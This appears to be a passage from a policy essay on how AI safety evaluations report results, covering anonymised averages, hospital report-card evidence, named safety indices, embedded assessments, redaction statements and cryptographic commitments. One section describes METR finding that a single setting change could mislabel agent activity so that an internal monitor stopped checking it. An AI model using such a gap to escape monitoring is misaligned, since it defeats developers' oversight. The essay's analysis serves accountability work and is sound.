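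Fixed bands would show the difference, with four systems below 25% and one between 50% and 75%. But a minimum group size would also forbid publishing these bands, because the upper one has only one member. Noise would obscure the difference too. If the fifth system's score rose from 2% to 60%, the mean would rise by less than 12 points, well within noise with a standard deviation of 28 points. Even if the evaluator reported only whether any system scored above 50%, at ε = 1 the answer would have to be wrong at least 27% of the time, because the true answer can depend on one developer. A better formula can't fix these failures, because each rule is meant to make one contributor's result hard to see.

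Suppression can also reveal part of what it hides. If an evaluator publishes a total every year and then withholds it under a dominance rule, readers learn that one developer now accounts for most of the incidents, and they may guess wrongly which one.

There is a good case for having evaluators publish only the average and send outliers to a regulator. A regulator can question the developer, order a new test and perhaps require a fix, whereas publishing a weakness may help attackers before it is fixed. Laws and courts already divide information this way. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to a state office and the public gets only combined information. Under the Agri Stats settlement, the company's subsidiary must normally give officials and a monitor the raw data and the names behind any new price category, while its customers see only combined prices. The government chooses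 the monitor and Agri Stats pays. Those officials check whether enough companies contribute data to each price, so the settlement shows that confidential access is workable but not that it would catch a dangerous system.

An evaluator that flags outliers among AI systems would have to decide in advance what counts as an outlier. A rule that flags systems far from the average would miss a danger that every system shared, so the evaluator also needs an absolute limit. It should also expect false alarms. If it tests six equally safe systems and flags any score more than two standard errors above their true level, it will flag at least one about 13% of the time. A second test can remove most of these errors before anyone acts on them.

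The regulator must also have the power to act, and the evaluator's contract must allow the evaluator to share the result. Many evaluators get access under confidentiality terms, and they can't keep a promise to report outliers if those terms forbid it. A national regulator may have no authority over a foreign developer or over an open model that people have already downloaded.

The public would still have to trust the regulator, because nobody outside could tell whether it had fixed the problem or ignored it. Customers would keep using the system without knowing it was weak. Reviewers with full access could check the regulator's response, and the regulator could publish the number of referrals, how long each took and whether it ended in a fix. The public would learn more even from "one referral, unresolved after 90 days" than from a mean of 13%.

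For systems already in public use, the evaluator could also agree with each developer, before testing begins, on a deadline for fixing serious weaknesses. If the developer misses it, the evaluator would be free to name the system and describe the risk without explaining how to exploit it. A developer with strong safeguards gives up little by agreeing. If a developer refuses, the evaluator at least knows before testing that its report may have to leave out the worst result.

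## What is lost when developers are not named, and who can make up for it?

A company choosing an AI system learns little from an average that hides one dangerous system, and a regulator reading the same average doesn't know which developer to question. The developer with the weakest safeguards also faces no public pressure to improve them. Naming developers would solve these problems, but some developers might then refuse tests that require their cooperation. An evaluator that withholds names can make up for part of the loss by letting an outsider with fuller access check the results.

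### Public, private and no reports on hospitals

Some of the most direct evidence that naming changes behaviour comes from hospitals. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of Wisconsin employers that buys health care together, published a safety report on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications in five kinds of care as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. The report listed hospitals in order of performance and highlighted the top group in colour. The local newspaper carried it as an insert, and employers posted it to their staff.

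Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, 2003) compared these 24 hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals. They randomly assigned the 98 to get either a private report on their own results or no report, and later excluded seven for lack of data. About nine months after publication, they asked hospitals which improvement activities they had under way. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (*Hospital Performance Reports*, 2005) then checked patients' outcomes over two years.

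| Measure | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities to improve obstetric care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Activities to improve cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | About 7 of 12 |

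Hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those in the public report, but far fewer acted to improve them. They were no more likely to act than hospitals that received no report. This matters for AI because evaluators often give developers private feedback and publish results without naming them. In 2024, for example, the UK AI Security Institute sent each developer detailed findings on its own system but identified the systems to the public only by colour.

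The study has weaknesses. The researchers did not choose the 24 public hospitals at random, and years of pressure from the employers' group may have made those hospitals more responsive. About 5 of the 12 poor performers with no report also improved, so some of the recovery at hospitals with reports may be ordinary fluctuation.

The advantage of public over private reports also depends on one hospital. In an analysis that adjusted for hospital size, the two groups improved about equally, and both improved more than the group with no report. A large regional hospital whose rating had fallen held down the public group's average. Without it, the average improvement was 0.69 for the public group, 0.37 for the private group and 0.10 for the group with no report. But excluding a hospital after seeing its result is questionable, so the study's support for public reporting is weaker than it looks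 in the table.

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no significant change in market share, so reputation is a more likely explanation for the hospitals' response than patients switching hospitals. Before publication, 40% of the people surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Among those who had seen or heard about the report, 63% could do so soon afterwards and 46% two years later. Most doctors in the area practised at only one hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. Many businesses can switch AI models more easily, so an AI developer with a bad result might lose customers as well as reputation.

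Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied hospital report cards in 11 communities and found that some prompted improvement while others had less effect. Employers and hospitals had disagreed about how to measure quality and whether to publish the results at all. Hibbard and colleagues think a report needs to circulate widely and make the best and worst performers obvious, with another report expected to follow. Adding names to dozens of technical charts would not by itself meet those conditions.

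### What named AI indices achieve

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Because it named the companies, it could give each one specific advice, which it could not have done by publishing only an industry average. It urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and told Google DeepMind that outsiders could not see which internal body could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

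It is less clear whether such indices change behaviour. Wan and colleagues, who run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, report that companies developed internal processes for disclosure in response to the 2024 edition. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but the scores of Meta and Mistral fell steeply in 2025 even though the index named them. The redesigned indicators may explain some of this, and nobody knows how transparent the companies would have been without an index.

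The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, naming companies would do more to improve the weakest than to encourage the best, and the weakest often matter most for safety.

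An index built on public information can also include companies that don't cooperate. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral although none of them returned its survey. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased system can't do this.

But critics can object to how the indices calculate their scores. The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within an area, so each reviewer decides which matter most. Not every reviewer grades every area, and individual grades stay confidential, so readers can't reproduce the averages. Very small differences can determine a company's rank. Z.ai placed just above Alibaba Cloud, with 0.88 points against 0.87 on a 4.3-point scale, although Alibaba Cloud's letter grades were the same in five areas and higher in the sixth. Rounding scores to letter grades can explain the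 mismatch, but readers should treat the two companies as tied.

Weights can make it easier to trace how a score was reached. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to assess 12 companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies would manage catastrophic risks. Someone still has to choose the weights, but if they are published, readers who disagree can try others.

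The more serious problem is that both indices depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Completing its survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond loses credit for that as well as for anything the survey would have revealed. Wan and colleagues found that companies that put more effort into reporting scored considerably higher. A company with good safety practices that puts little effort into reporting could therefore rank below one with worse practices that reports more.

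### What naming can cost

Naming developers may make them less willing to cooperate. In 2026 xAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. Nobody has shown that earlier grades caused xAI not to respond. The institute could grade xAI without its cooperation, but an evaluator could not have run a test that required xAI's unreleased model.

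The risk that a developer will stop cooperating if named is a good reason to withhold its name, but only when the evaluator needs its help. A developer that objects to being named can't prevent tests of a system it has already released, although it may refuse to help test the next one.

Naming can also make staff less candid. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that reviewers can't see. Courts can also demand documents that a developer has shared, as when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While reviews remain voluntary, only developers that accept them take on these legal and reputational risks.

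The Wisconsin hospitals resented the public report. Staff at the named hospitals rated its validity at 2.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 among staff whose hospitals had received private reports. Among the named hospitals, those with the lowest scores trusted the data least. But staff in all three groups questioned how hospitals coded their records and how the report adjusted for patients' risks, so resentment doesn't fully explain the criticism.

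A third drawback of naming companies is that they may work on their scores instead of on safety. When Hibbard and colleagues asked staff at the named hospitals how their scores would rise, 15% said only changes in coding practices would raise them. The three groups of hospitals put most of their effort into the same areas, such as pain control and preventing falls, and the named hospitals did more than the others only in the kinds of care that the report had rated. An AI developer could similarly strengthen its safeguards against the requests in a well-known test and leave others unprotected. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping their questions private and replacing them regularly, but they then need to keep some questions the same to compare one year with the next.

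### From a bare statement to a full report

If developers won't accept named results, an evaluator can still tell the public that someone has examined each company closely. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The staff member found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitor no longer checked it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

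*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four levels of public disclosure:

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | What it still can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Whether a review took place |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer, purpose and dates | What the evaluator found, or whether the developer fixed it |
| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Whether the evidence supports the findings |
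| A detailed report | The methods, evidence, unresolved questions and perhaps the terms of the review | The importance of redacted evidence, unless the evaluator explains it |

Disclosing only that a review took place can mislead readers, who may assume that the developer passed it. A summary gives readers findings, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgement. A detailed report lets readers look for gaps in the reasoning and lets other developers learn from the weaknesses it describes. However, it takes longer to prepare and exposes more sensitive material, so fewer developers may agree to it.

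A developer might accept a summary or detailed report only with an exit clause, which lets it block the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. Readers can learn something from a blocked report. Suppose 20% of reviews find a serious problem, and developers block 75% of those reports but only 10% of the others. Out of 100 reviews, developers would block 15 reports with serious problems and 8 without. A reader who sees only the purpose and dates should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 65%. If the evaluator had kept the whole review secret, the reader would have had no reason to raise that estimate.

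The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove findings just for being unflattering. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, why it rejected the others and what progress it had made.

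Current practice gives developers more control than this. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach, their agreement let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but neither commitment guarantees that the public will see the findings.

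Private reporting can still get problems fixed. During METR's assessment, Anthropic took less than a day to fix a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored. But METR's public account describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators report first to a named senior employee, then take serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to a government. A regulator who received such a report would know the developer's name even if the public did not.

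### Redaction statements

A redaction statement tells readers whether material they can't see would change a report's conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outside reviewer can write one. Anthropic gave METR its full report and the version with redactions, and asked for public comment on four points:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
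- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate, so readers knew that the unmarked passages were complete. METR agreed that the missing details could plausibly help competitors and thought publishing them would bring little or no benefit.

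METR found that some redactions were material, namely those concerning the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this evidence. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used for the newer model, but Anthropic kept the estimate secret and METR could not directly verify it. Readers learned where the argument depended on hidden evidence, but had to take that evidence on trust.

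A redaction statement covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed. If a developer leaves an embarrassing fact out of the full version, the reviewer has no redaction to assess. METR tried to reduce this risk by asking Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, but it could not publish the answers. Anthropic also had the right under a nondisclosure agreement to review METR's text before publication, and it made no changes.

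The practice has continued. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, using a version with five passages that are not in the public one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied the idea to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. In a single statement at the top of the public report, METR says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions.

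That statement gives readers less assurance than the marks in Anthropic's report. Companies could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, so readers can't tell how many were removed or from where.

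A redaction statement in a report of averages should also cover missing results. For example, a reviewer could write that six developers took part, that one refused permission to publish, and that including its result would not have changed the direction of the trend. Before publishing this, the reviewer would need to check that it didn't reveal which developer refused.

### Fixing the rules before the results

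An evaluator can make results from unnamed developers more credible by committing to its methods before testing. It could publish a plan that states the number of systems, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the conditions for withholding a figure. Readers could then compare the report with the plan to check whether the evaluator left out an awkward result.

Some details have to stay secret, such as the questions and the developers' names. The evaluator can still commit to them with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The evaluator publishes

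commitment = H(random number, secret file)

and keeps the random number and the file. Later it shows both to a reviewer, who recalculates the string. If it matches, the evaluator has not changed the file. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could hash every whole-number score from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 strings matched.

Suppose an evaluator publishes a commitment to each of six results as soon as the test ends, before the developer sees the score. If the final average covers only five systems, readers know that one result is missing. A confidential reviewer can open all six commitments and recalculate the average. A reviewer who opens only some of them could miss a falsified result. If an evaluator had falsified one of 12 results in its final report, a reviewer who opened three commitments at random would have a 25% chance of catching it, and about a 75% chance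 of catching at least one if four were falsified. With so few systems, reviewers should open every commitment.

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed since the evaluator committed to it, but the record may have been wrong from the start. An evaluator could also run a test twice and commit only to the better score. To prevent this, someone else would have to watch the tests or keep a complete log of the runs.

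A zero-knowledge proof could provide stronger evidence by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. For an AI test, the developer would first commit to the model's weights, and the evaluator would commit to the questions and the marking rule. A computer with access to all three would run the test and produce a proof that they gave the stated score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or the questions. To keep the system unnamed, the proof could show that the weights matched one of several public commitments without revealing which one.

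A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, so readers can check that the evaluator used the stated test. This method needs less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but readers have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer.

Neither method is ready to replace a human reviewer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tools probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become less cumbersome before evaluators can rely on them at scale. For example, secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Tests of AI agents would be especially hard to prove because an agent may work for hours with web pages and software outside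 the model. The proof would have to cover these too, or anyone relying on it would have to trust them.

Even a perfect proof would not show that the evaluator had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, that the questions were good, or that customers use the version that was tested. The developer could help with the last of these by publishing a commitment to the weights at release, but an outsider would still need evidence that the developer's public service runs those weights.

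### Withdrawal, permission and dependence

These designs can all fail if a developer leaves without readers knowing. In the pilot for the Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its nonpublic information. Readers can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished. Few people could have noticed a withdrawal, because METR's confidentiality policy hides such work even from most of its staff.

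An undisclosed withdrawal can change an average considerably. Suppose five developers' systems complete 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 45% of a set of harmful tasks, for a mean of 15%. If the last developer withdraws, the mean falls to 7.5%. If the evaluator discloses that one of five developers withdrew, readers can calculate that the mean for all five lies between 6% and 26%. That range is wide, but it keeps readers from treating 7.5% as the industry's average. The disclosure may also identify the developer if the other four are named, so evaluators should agree on it before testing starts.

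Developers can cause the same problem without withdrawing if they choose which results to release. Suppose scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and developers allow only scores above 50 to be published. The published mean will be about 75 instead of 50, however many developers are tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns of a similar effect when developers decide whether to commission a review at all, because they may commission one when they expect good news. As with a dominant developer's figures, the evaluator should get permission before the test to publish the results.

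Reviewers who depend on developers for access may also soften their own reports. METR is unusually open about this. It offered the silent exit partly to protect its working relationships with companies, and for the same reason it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers would not learn from the report which company is worst.

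Developers can limit a reviewer's work without changing the text. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Indices that name developers depend less on access, but their researchers can have ties to companies too. One researcher on the transparency index took a role at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

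The table shows how each design copes with these problems.

| Design | A developer withdraws unseen | The reviewer depends on access | Developers permit only good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named index based on public information | It can't withdraw, but can stop disclosing | Low risk | They can still choose what to disclose |
| Statement that a review took place | Prevented if disclosure is agreed in advance | No protection | No findings to check |
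| Detailed report under the evaluator's control | Prevented only if there is no silent exit | Partly protected by access rights agreed in advance | Mostly prevented if there is no exit clause |
| Redaction statement | Revealed only if it covers missing developers | No protection if the same reviewer writes it | Reveals whether the missing material matters |
| Commitments before and during testing | A missing result is visible if testing has begun | A second reviewer can check the records | Reveals how many results are missing |
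| Cryptographic proof of a test | No protection | Anyone can check the calculation | Developers can publish only the proofs they like |

Commitments show that a result is missing, and a redaction statement can complement them by explaining whether the omission matters. Whoever writes the statement should not need the developers' goodwill for future work. A retired specialist or a government auditor, for example, could inspect the records once and need no further access.

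Employment rules can reduce other pressures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators between reviews, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and making them wait before joining a company they assessed or one of its competitors. Rotation is difficult while few people have the necessary skills, and each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems.

Laws can go further by making access a duty. The US nuclear regulator places at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and a plant's owner can't send them away for an unwelcome finding. In AI, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. But because the developer hires the auditor, an auditor who wants the contract again the following year has a reason to be lenient.
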